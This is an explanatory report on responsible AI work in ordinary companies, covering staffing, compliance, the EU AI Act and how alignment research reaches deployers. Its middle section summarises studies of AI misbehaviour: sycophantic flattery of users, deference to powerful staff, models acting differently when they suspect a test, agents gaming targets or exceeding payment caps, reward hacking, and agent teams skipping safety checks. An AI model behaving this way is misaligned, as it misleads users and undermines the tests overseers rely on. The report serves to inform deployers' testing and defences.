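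In ISACA's survey of privacy professionals across industries, 65% said their job was more stressful than five years earlier. The most common source of stress was the speed of technological change, which 71% mentioned, up from 63% the year before. Some of the added stress over the five years may come from promotion, as people who stay in a field tend to take on more responsibility. The results probably mix technology firms with ordinary companies, and they don't measure how much of the stress comes from AI.

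In the IAPP profession survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation's AI governance budget was too small for what it had to do, and 18% said it was sufficient. Many studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, mostly at technology firms, link understaffing to burnout, because practitioners take on work outside their formal roles to keep RAI going. In some of these studies, colleagues avoided RAI and chose projects with better resources, which left even more work for the few who remained.

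Besides working long hours, some practitioners suffer emotional and moral fatigue. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes this fatigue, especially among those who repeatedly raise concerns about fairness in organisations that reward speed. It recommends building ethical checks into the development process so that they don't depend on a few determined people. An RAI lead who can point to a rule doesn't have to win the same argument on every project, and so will tire less quickly.

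It is hard to tell how many companies cut their RAI teams or renamed the jobs in 2025 and 2026. Deng and colleagues report that some specialist RAI roles lack job security, but job titles are a poor guide to what happens to the work. If the insurer abolished the RAI lead's post and made its privacy officer "head of privacy and AI governance", a count of job titles would show one responsible AI job lost and one AI governance job gained, while a count of staff would show one person fewer. Neither count would show whether the privacy officer still had two weeks for a full review. The change wouldn't appear in job advertisements either, because the insurer wouldn't have advertised anything.

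### A new profession or a new duty

The pay figures and the certificate could be signs of a new profession. People who work only on AI governance earn more than people who work only on privacy, and recruiters publish separate salary ranges for them. Some companies also have large specialist teams, though in the IAPP survey teams of more than 20 were mainly in organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Smaller organisations tend to look for one person who can do everything.

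For most ordinary companies, the evidence is stronger that existing staff are taking on an extra duty. Far more organisations expected to need people for this work than were recruiting them. Half of the privacy job advertisements mentioned AI, but few put it in the title. People who combined AI governance with privacy had a higher median salary than those who worked only on AI governance. If employers saw AI governance as a separate profession, one might expect them to pay specialists at least as much.

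Privacy may have gone through the same stages. It also drew its people from other fields, and it grew quickly around 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Yener and colleagues note that IAPP membership rose from 30,000 in 2017 to more than 50,000 in 2019. But the GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, while the EU AI Act does not require an AI officer. A company can meet its obligations under the Act by assigning them to an existing employee, and a mid-sized insurer with a tight budget has good reason to do so.

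Entry-level jobs would be a better sign of a separate profession than high salaries. If companies start hiring graduates as junior AI governance analysts, and those analysts can later move to the same job at another employer, the field will have its own career path. For now, a young person who wants to do this work at a bank or a hospital would probably do better to start in privacy, risk or data analysis and ask to work on AI reviews.

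## How much alignment research reaches deployers

Someone who moves into AI reviews from privacy or risk has probably had little reason to read alignment research. Much of it is about how to train models, which most banks, hospitals and retailers never do. But some findings are about how models behave in use, and a deployer could act on these without access to the training. The table lists five of these findings, each with an invented example from the insurer.

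| Finding | How it might appear at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Models flatter users | A handler writes that a claim looks fraudulent, and the assistant lists reasons to agree |
| Fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour | The vendor trains the model on 500 good letters, and it then agrees to invent grounds for refusing a claim |
| Models can recognise tests | The chatbot is careful with "Test Customer 1" and careless with real customers |
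| Agents may reach a goal by unintended means | An agent with a target for closing complaints pays customers to go away |
| Teams of agents check less | Six agents each handle part of a claim, and none reads the final letter |

None of the studies cited here measured how many deployers know about these findings. The only evidence is indirect and comes mostly from companies' habits, which may have other causes.

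### Assistants that agree with the user

Alignment researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users and side with their opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured its effect on 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% expected the opposite. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no AI.

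Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but other experiments are less reassuring. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites one in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position, and another in which it made it harder for them to correct misconceptions in a technical task. A handler who has misread a policy would have similar trouble correcting the mistake.

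Agents can also defer to powerful people. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models from seven vendors in simulated company workflows. In one workflow, agents investigated an incident after someone had wrongly blamed a supplier. They endorsed the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over them. In the vice president's case, they also looked at less of the evidence. When the workflow included an independent evidence check, none of 20 new runs blamed the supplier.

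*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. The insurer could therefore tell handlers to ask "Does the policy cover this?" instead of writing "I think we should decline this". It could also give the assistant 50 old claims twice, once with a note that the handler wants to pay and once with a note that the handler wants to decline, and count how often the recommendation changes. None of the company tests described in the previous section included this comparison.

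### Further training that weakens safety

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, for instance to make it write in a company's house style. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Filters for toxic content can't catch such examples because nothing in them is toxic. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers picked harmless examples that the model treated as similar to harmful ones. Training on them made the model less safe.

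*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites the same problem in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse. If a company trains it on hundreds of letters that get straight to the point, it may stop beginning that way.

The insurer or its vendor should therefore repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning and include requests the model used to refuse. If it refused 95 of 100 improper requests before training and 70 afterwards, better letters probably don't justify the change. Training for less time may also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on models that gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. In some cases, stopping the training once the model had made 75% to 87%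 of its progress on the task kept it aligned.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also states that organisations routinely fine-tune models without realising that this may compromise safety, but none of the studies cited here counted how many organisations do this. The best sign that this research has reached a deployer comes from the public sector, where Goh and colleagues at Singapore's GovTech test finished applications partly because of the research. Many companies, like most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production*, don't fine-tune at all, so they avoid the problem without having to know about it.

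### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves the same way with real customers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

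*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, comes closer to measuring behaviour. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. The study's other two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, showed the same pattern. But obvious hazards might explain the difference, since they could both look like tests and make a model more careful. In one episode, the model suspected a test, considered refusing, and then poured the liquid as instructed.

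The practical lesson is to make tests resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as models do in live use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a similar method for agents, which replays real work and adds the test at the end.

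The insurer could replay its own chatbot conversations whenever the vendor plans an update, after removing personal details and checking that data protection law allows it. It could also search the chatbot's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, if the vendor provides access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks occur in tests and in live use, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

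Some deployers already test with real material, as Changi General Hospital did with its patient records. Realistic cases are better tests whether or not an application can detect that it is being tested, and nothing in the accounts cited here suggests that the hospital was worried about such detection.

### Agents that take shortcuts

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow their instructions literally but violate constraints that people took for granted. An agent might, for example, prioritise a performance target over obeying the law. In some tests, agents recognised that they were violating a constraint and did so anyway.

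Ma and colleagues simulated a customer service department in which five agents could each compensate the same customer. Each agent had its own payment limit, and a separate cap applied to the customer's total. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the cap. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform, the agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. After a change to the workflow, the combined payments stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. But the researchers tested this change with only one model, and an auditing agent reported a further problem in nine of the 20 runs.

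The insurer could have its payment software refuse any payment that would break the cap, whatever the agents decide. It could also judge agents on a measure they can't see. For example, if an agent can see how many complaints it has closed, its manager might count how many of those customers complain again within 30 days. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for coding agents by keeping some tests hidden from them, and cites a proof that an agent can exploit almost any stand-in for a goal.

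Companies restrict most of the agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* to a limited number of steps before a person intervenes. The limit gives an agent fewer chances to take a harmful shortcut, but the survey doesn't show whether companies set it for that reason.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each of these and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost would be $1,445.

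The agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by a team of one project manager agent and eight programmer agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about five for two less capable models. When the task was recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a team of agents that does well on one task will do well on another.

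The likely cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task and a smaller share on the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety document for the whole team with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. A company could try this by rewriting its agents' instructions. It should still test the result, because Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models. They also treated a single agent's choices as the target, and a particular hospital may want a different balance.

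The study appeared in November 2026, so companies have had little time to respond, and there is no evidence here that any deployer has done so. Managers may still find the advice familiar, because people on large projects also assume that somebody else is checking.

### What providers build into the model

Alignment research could reach deployers through the model itself, through documents, through tools and standards, or through people. The model route takes deployers the least effort, because the provider does the work. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a provider document that records the withdrawal of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and describes a training signal against sycophancy. Users could benefit from such changes without knowing the term "sycophancy".

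But they also don't learn how much of the problem remains. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in the main experiment. A company that assumes its provider has solved the problem has no reason to test for it, or to wonder whether its own fine-tuning has brought it back.

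### What model and system cards leave out

Providers can also write down what they know about a model in a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. All but two had a model card. About 75% had information specifically about safety, and 21% had a policy on acceptable uses.

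Much of the safety information was too vague to use. A model card might include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests or failures. Cards also rarely identified the other models that had influenced the training, so a deployer could not tell where the model's safety behaviour came from. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

The topics covered in model documentation also don't always suit an ordinary company. An insurer would have more use for information about harmful bias than about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Chae and colleagues found terms related to those dangers in the documentation of 256 models, but terms related to harmful bias in only 183.

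Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards along with documents for five leading models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. About 65% of the 100 cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

They then scored the documentation of 50 models. Each model could earn up to four points for documenting deceptive behaviour, and together the models missed 148 of the 200 available points (74%). They missed 62% of the points for hallucinations, or invented facts. Three language models decided each score by majority vote, using material from online searches, so some low scores may mean that the information was hard to find. A high score shows that a document covers the topic in detail, but the provider's tests may still have been poor.

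Companies that use the best-known models can learn more. According to Mamirov and colleagues, OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 cover deception and sycophancy, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 cover reward hacking, which means earning a high score by unintended means. But providers don't share a format. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat note that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products where other companies publish system cards. The Red Hat authors warn that such differences will confuse customers who want to compare products, and propose giving each known safety hazard its own identifier, as the software industry already does for security flaws.

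An RAI lead also has to know which model a vendor uses to find the right card, and the insurer's vendor did not name its model. None of these studies measured whether deployers read the cards.

### What tools and standards carry

Companies can follow a standard without reading the research behind it. Two common ones are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain how the contents of a system card could help a company meet them. The card's list of known limitations, for example, could inform an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001.

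A finding loses detail when it becomes a category in a standard. Chae and colleagues based their search terms on a NIST list of generative AI risks, which includes "harmful bias or homogenization". An RAI lead who reads that heading could think to look for unfair treatment, but would not learn from it to give the assistant the same claim twice with opposite opinions. Standards also take time to write, so the November 2026 results on agent teams are unlikely to be in any that companies use today.

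Software preserves more of the method. Ma et al., Li et al. and Srinivasan et al. all released tools that companies could use, but these tools still require judgement. Li et al. found that questions which reveal one model's ability to recognise tests may work little better than guessing on another model. In Ma et al.'s tests, an auditing agent found all 44 failures it was supposed to find, but also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without such a failure. Some of those problems may have been real, but only someone who knows the workflow could tell. Practitioners who ran every metric in a fairness toolkit without understanding the metrics had the same difficulty.

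### What practitioners learn from courses and colleagues

For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at four technology companies and 24 people who had created responsible AI training. Most participants had learned on the job by searching for papers, courses and internal guides, following people on social media, and asking colleagues. Many worried about whether their sources were reliable.

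What they found also depended on the search terms they knew. One participant pointed out that a newcomer might not know the company used the term "responsible AI". The same problem probably keeps people from finding alignment research. An RAI lead who wonders why the claims assistant always agrees with handlers would have to know the word "sycophancy" to find most of the relevant studies.

The training often focused on fairness metrics, toolkits and the company's own review procedures. The topic closest to alignment research was adversarial testing, or red teaming. Trainers were also under pressure to keep courses short. One designed an exercise that anyone could do in 45 minutes to an hour. Another said that employees knew their company had RAI principles but could not name any. Such employees are unlikely to remember a slide about fine-tuning either.

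These interviews come from technology companies and predate most of the results described here. Ordinary companies may rely more on consultants and testing firms to learn about research. In the Singapore pilot, PwC warned about using judge models from the same family as the model being tested. This matches research cited by Ma and colleagues, in which models tended to favour their own output, so at least one research result seems to have reached deployers this way.

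### Two research communities

People who design RAI training can teach only what they have come across. Researchers in AI ethics, which covers topics such as fairness and accountability, mostly work apart from those in AI safety, which includes alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

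The division is less complete than this suggests. Of the researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that the two fields share several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A language model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the tensions between the fields, and only 59 papers as trying to bridge them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on a narrow technical problem may omit the other field because it isn't relevant.

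Neither analysis measures what practitioners know. An RAI lead who has never co-authored a paper can still read about sycophancy, and two researchers who write together may never speak to a deployer. The division could still affect practitioners through the courses they take. If the people who write RAI courses mainly know ethics research, they will teach fairness metrics and leave out fine-tuning.

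### Can deployers leave alignment to providers?

Perhaps it doesn't matter if little of this research reaches deployers. Nobody expects an insurer to understand how its email supplier encrypts messages. Thousands of companies would also waste effort repeating the work of a few model developers, with less expertise and no access to the training. The argument holds only if providers find and fix alignment problems before release, their tests cover the ways companies use the models, the fixes still work after companies adapt the models, and providers disclose the problems that remain.

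Providers do find many problems. Williams and colleagues predicted how often different kinds of misbehaviour would occur after a model's release. For those that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. But they predicted that "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

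The assumption about coverage is weaker. For their main predictions, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They excluded conversations with attached files. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. The insurer's chatbot would use the API, and its claims assistant routinely reads files. OpenAI may test such uses in other ways, and it has good reasons not to read its customers' conversations, but not reading them leaves customers with more to check themselves.

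Whether a provider's fixes survive depends on how the company uses the model. An employee who uses a chat assistant unmodified changes very little. A company that fine-tunes the model or combines several agents may lose some of the safe behaviour the provider tested, as the experiments on fine-tuning and agent teams show. The provider often can't know when this happens.

The studies of model cards suggest that a deployer can't count on disclosure from the provider, especially for open-weight models. Even complete disclosure would leave out risks specific to the deployer's use, because the provider doesn't know what that use is.

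In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected public statements from 101 Australian government agencies about their use of AI. Many list Microsoft 365 Copilot as a main application. The researchers conclude that these agencies can rely on Microsoft's safeguards for risks to the platform, such as weak data security, but not for risks that come from what staff ask Copilot to do, such as drafting policy or summarising sensitive briefings. The statements are short, so the agencies may be doing more than they disclose.

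An agency like this can reasonably leave Copilot's training to Microsoft. But if an official asks Copilot to summarise the case for a minister's preferred option, somebody at the agency has to know that the summary may leave out the case against it.

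## Whether the job is turning into compliance

An official who checks Copilot's summaries for one-sidedness is probably not following any rule. But much other RAI work starts from a rule, and that share may grow as AI laws take effect.

A year-long diary kept by the invented insurer's RAI lead could show whether the job is mainly compliance. It is if the lead spends most of the time matching documents to legal requirements, wins arguments only by citing the law, and adds to the records without changing the systems. By the last measure, the review of the claims assistant was more than compliance, because it kept water damage claims away from a tool that handled them badly.

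Compliance can also change systems. If a law forces a company to repair a biased credit model, the person who spends all year repairing it is doing compliance work that matters. Compliance becomes symbolic when the company sets up the procedure but leaves the model as it was.

### How a procedure comes to count as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happens in American anti-discrimination law, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises both accounts and applies them to AI.

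The process begins with a vague duty. A law forbids discrimination at work, for example, but doesn't say what an employer must do to prevent it. Employers decide for themselves, and they tend to choose visible measures such as a written policy, a training course or a complaints office. In early lawsuits, judges merely mention the complaints office in their decisions. Later they treat it as relevant to whether the employer complied, and eventually some accept it as proof, so an employer may win even if its complaints office has never upheld a complaint.

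Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law gets part of its content from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Waldman's example from privacy is the GDPR, which requires a company to have one of six reasons for processing personal data. One is the company's "legitimate interests", which the regulation barely describes, so company lawyers have a lot of room to argue for a definition that suits their employer.

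For the same thing to happen with AI, the law would have to be vague, companies would have to respond with procedures that change little, and courts or regulators would have to accept those procedures as good conduct.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU AI Act puts most of its demands on providers, but ordinary companies that deploy AI have duties too.

| Duty | Which deployers | Applies from |
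|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work | All | February 2025 |
| Make sure customers know they are talking to a chatbot | Those that offer chatbots | August 2026 |
| Follow the provider's instructions, assign human overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs, and inform affected workers and customers | Users of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |

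The dates reflect an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The new Article 113 sets the December 2027 date for the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The list includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original date was 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), so companies gained 16 months. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, the year the Act takes full effect according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

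The delay did not cover chatbots. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that deployers still had to disclose them to customers from August 2026. The Act formally places this duty on the chatbot's provider, but a bank that builds its own chatbot on an outside model may also be the provider.

Most of what the insurer's RAI lead did is not in the table. The Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but this insurer sells home and motor policies and uses its assistant for claims. If the insurer operated in the EU, its assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Data protection and insurance law would still apply, but the AI Act would not have required the test on 300 old claims or the limit on water damage. An RAI lead who did only what the Act requires would have had little reason to look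 at the assistant.

A bank's credit model is on the list, and the duties attached to it are vague in the way Edelman and Waldman describe. The bank must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It could do this by entering a manager's name on a form, or by giving a trained lender the power to suspend the model and the time to use it. Either way, the bank would have an overseer on paper.

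The duty doesn't apply yet, so no one knows whether courts will accept the form. But if a bank follows EU financial rules on internal governance, the Act treats it as having met the duty to monitor its high-risk AI. This is a reasonable way to avoid making validators do the same work twice. It also means that a bank can prove it monitors its credit model by showing that its governance arrangements are in order, regardless of how the model affects applicants.

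The delay could make the duties clearer. It was meant to allow time for standards and other support to be in place before the duties apply, according to an official notice reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is less hopeful, and thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI and calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real. If Raposo is right about the changes, the bank will face much the same question about its overseer in December 2027.

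### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is far more precise about what an employer has to produce. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as in the earlier loan model example.

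If a hiring tool has the same ratio as that model, 0.6, Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish the figure. The employer can keep using the tool unchanged, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue under discrimination law.

The law is vague about which tools it covers. It applies when a tool's output replaces a recruiter's judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide whether their tools meet this test. An employer that expects a poor ratio, such as 0.6, therefore has an incentive to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions and the law doesn't apply.

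To find out how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers call the result "null compliance". The sample included many ordinary employers, which makes it better evidence about them than most studies of RAI work.

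In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit which found that the city department enforcing the law had not checked companies thoroughly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied on complaints but had received only two in about two years, and few candidates can complain about a tool if the employer never told them about it.

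The employers Edelman studied built procedures because they feared lawsuits. Most employers in New York had so little to fear that they could skip even the procedures. A precise but weakly enforced rule seems to produce less paperwork than a vague rule backed by a real threat, and there is no sign that the precise rule produces fairer hiring.

### Winning an argument by citing the law

The best evidence on which arguments win comes from technology firms. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. They deliberately excluded legal and policy staff, so the finding that law mattered so much doesn't come from lawyers.

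Citing regulation was the most effective way to get a product team to act. One interviewee recommended using the legal department as a referee, because a lawyer who says a regulation requires something "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Interviewees also warned product teams about expensive lawsuits. Some companies had set up whole teams to document models or reduce unfairness in ad delivery because existing or expected laws called for it.

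Failing that, interviewees argued that an ethical product was a better product. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people will lose customers, so fixing it helps sales. Some used this argument to avoid a debate about values, while others believed that ethics and quality were the same thing. A public scandal also gave interviewees more power than usual for a while, and some kept part of it afterwards. One engineer's emergency fix for sensitive content grew into a permanent project.

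These arguments leave out some problems. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there is no legal risk in the near future and fairness would make the product perform worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Problems that affect few people are also hard to present as quality problems. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because such a small amount of content would not improve the product team's main figures.

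Some interviewees said that legal compliance had taken over much of their team's work, leaving too little room for work such as explaining decisions to users. One had worked on explanations until the team switched to compliance, and felt that the team now served the company and its regulators more than the people using its products. Ahlawat and colleagues call what remains "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

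This approach would miss groups like the insurer's customers with limited English, whose claims the assistant tended to query. They are a small share of customers, the AI Act probably doesn't cover the assistant, and the average looks good because everyone else's claims are handled faster. An RAI lead who had learned to raise only legal and quality problems might not have mentioned them.

Interviewees also had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One had helped build a fairness metric into the company's testing platform and said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another, brought in before a major launch, was told to do their best in the three months left, but was also told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Their company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, so it could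 have shown a regulator impressive paperwork.

Judging by which arguments persuade managers, responsible AI work at these technology firms was already largely compliance in 2023, before the EU AI Act had passed. The argument from regulation is probably even stronger in a bank or hospital, where managers are used to regulators. Those managers may also be used to hearing about harm to patients or borrowers, but researchers have not interviewed enough of them to know whether arguments about harm persuade them.

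### How much time the AI Act takes

The little evidence there is suggests that people don't spend enough time on compliance for it to have taken over the job. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and then surveyed 15 people in early 2026. Fourteen considered the AI Act at least rather important for their organisation or projects. Yet seven spent less than ten hours a month (about 6% of full-time hours) working out what rules such as the AI Act and the GDPR required of their projects and checking that the projects met them.

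Only one respondent's organisation had fully implemented the Act's requirements and was monitoring them. Six of the 15 said their projects relied on checklists, tables or wiki pages that people filled in by hand. None had software that collected the evidence automatically. Interviewees from industry said people fitted in work on the Act when they could, and one respondent's main difficulty was finding time for it alongside daily deadlines.

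Fifteen respondents are too few to show much about companies in general, and only two of them worked in industry or manufacturing. The others worked in research, consulting and IT. Lai and colleagues recruited through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so the respondents were probably more interested in the Act than most people. Many were also engineers or project managers, who would never spend most of their week on regulation. An RAI lead could divide their time very differently. Respondents expected the work to grow once the Act fully applied, and some expected it to grow by half or more.

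When asked what worried them about breaking the rules, 12 of the 15 chose legal liability and 10 chose damage to reputation. This fits the interviews at technology firms, where the risk that got attention was the company's own.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* reports that 10 of the 15 people interviewed, mostly at technology firms in Ireland and the UK, said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve. If the insurer's vendor has a certificate from such an auditor, the RAI lead can file it and the vendor can keep selling, even if nobody has tested the assistant on a flood claim.

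Compliance staff seem to be in a similar position with their own use of AI. *Inside the Mind of the CCO* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports on a survey of chief compliance officers, which found that most compliance teams allow AI use but governance lags behind.

### What compliance checkers check

A company short of time or legal knowledge may use a free online tool, where it answers questions about an AI system and gets a report on what the AI Act requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

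Ten of the 12 tools covered whether a use is banned and whether it is high-risk. Only five covered the duties of deployers, and only three covered the assessment of fundamental rights. The tools are good at classifying systems because that takes only a few questions, but checking human oversight or data quality requires evidence from the company. A retailer could therefore learn that its recruitment software is high-risk but not what to do about it.

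The team also ran six invented cases through eight questionnaire-based checkers, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified because the answer may depend on facts missing from the tool, but the reports often didn't name the missing fact. Words like "must" and "should" usually introduced a legal duty without any steps for meeting it. Only four of the eight checkers showed users whether they counted as a provider or a deployer, which determines most of what they have to do.

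None of the 12 checkers assessed whether a user's answers made sense. One chatbot-style checker classified a system as prohibited, then changed this to high-risk when the user objected. A claims manager who wants approval could keep objecting, or describe the system more favourably, then attach the resulting professional-looking document to the request.

Tao and colleagues warn that such reports may create a "false sense of compliance". They tested the reports but did not study how companies use them, so the harm is a prediction. They also selected the tools in September 2025, before the Act's amendment, and some of the tools have probably changed since. They advise using a checker for a first impression and never as evidence. An RAI lead following this advice would use the checker's report at the start of a review, before anyone has tested the system.

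### What companies write in their annual reports

Annual reports cover far more ordinary companies than any interview study. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify what 1,362 UK listed companies wrote about AI in 9,821 reports, mostly from 2020 to 2025. They graded each passage about risk by how much it told the reader:

- **Boilerplate** could appear in almost any report, such as a statement that AI is changing quickly and may affect the business.
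- **Moderate** passages name an area of risk, such as regulation, but don't explain how the harm would occur or what the company is doing about it.
- **Substantive** passages describe a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of reports in 2025 did so substantively. Those 67 reports were about one in ten of the 643 that mentioned the risk, a proportion that has barely changed since 2023.

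This looks like symbolic compliance, and Jaworski and Sutton say companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. They also offer more innocent explanations. Annual reports may encourage vague language, boards may not yet have anything specific to describe, and giving details may expose a company to lawsuits.

The same reports were substantive more often about companies' own use of AI (34%) than about its risks (10%). This casts some doubt on the idea that annual reports are vague simply by convention, since companies can evidently be specific when they want to. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because naming a system helps a passage qualify as substantive, and it is easier to name a system when describing its use than its dangers.

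Companies wrote even less about actual harm. Only five passages, in four of the reports studied, described a problem an AI system had already caused. Incidents are surely more common than that, so annual reports are a poor place to look for them.

A language model did the grading, and one person produced the labels used to check it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. More importantly, a detailed passage doesn't show that a system is safe. One of the researchers' examples of a substantive statement is that a company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act. That statement doesn't show whether the systems treat people better afterwards.

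### The case for compliance

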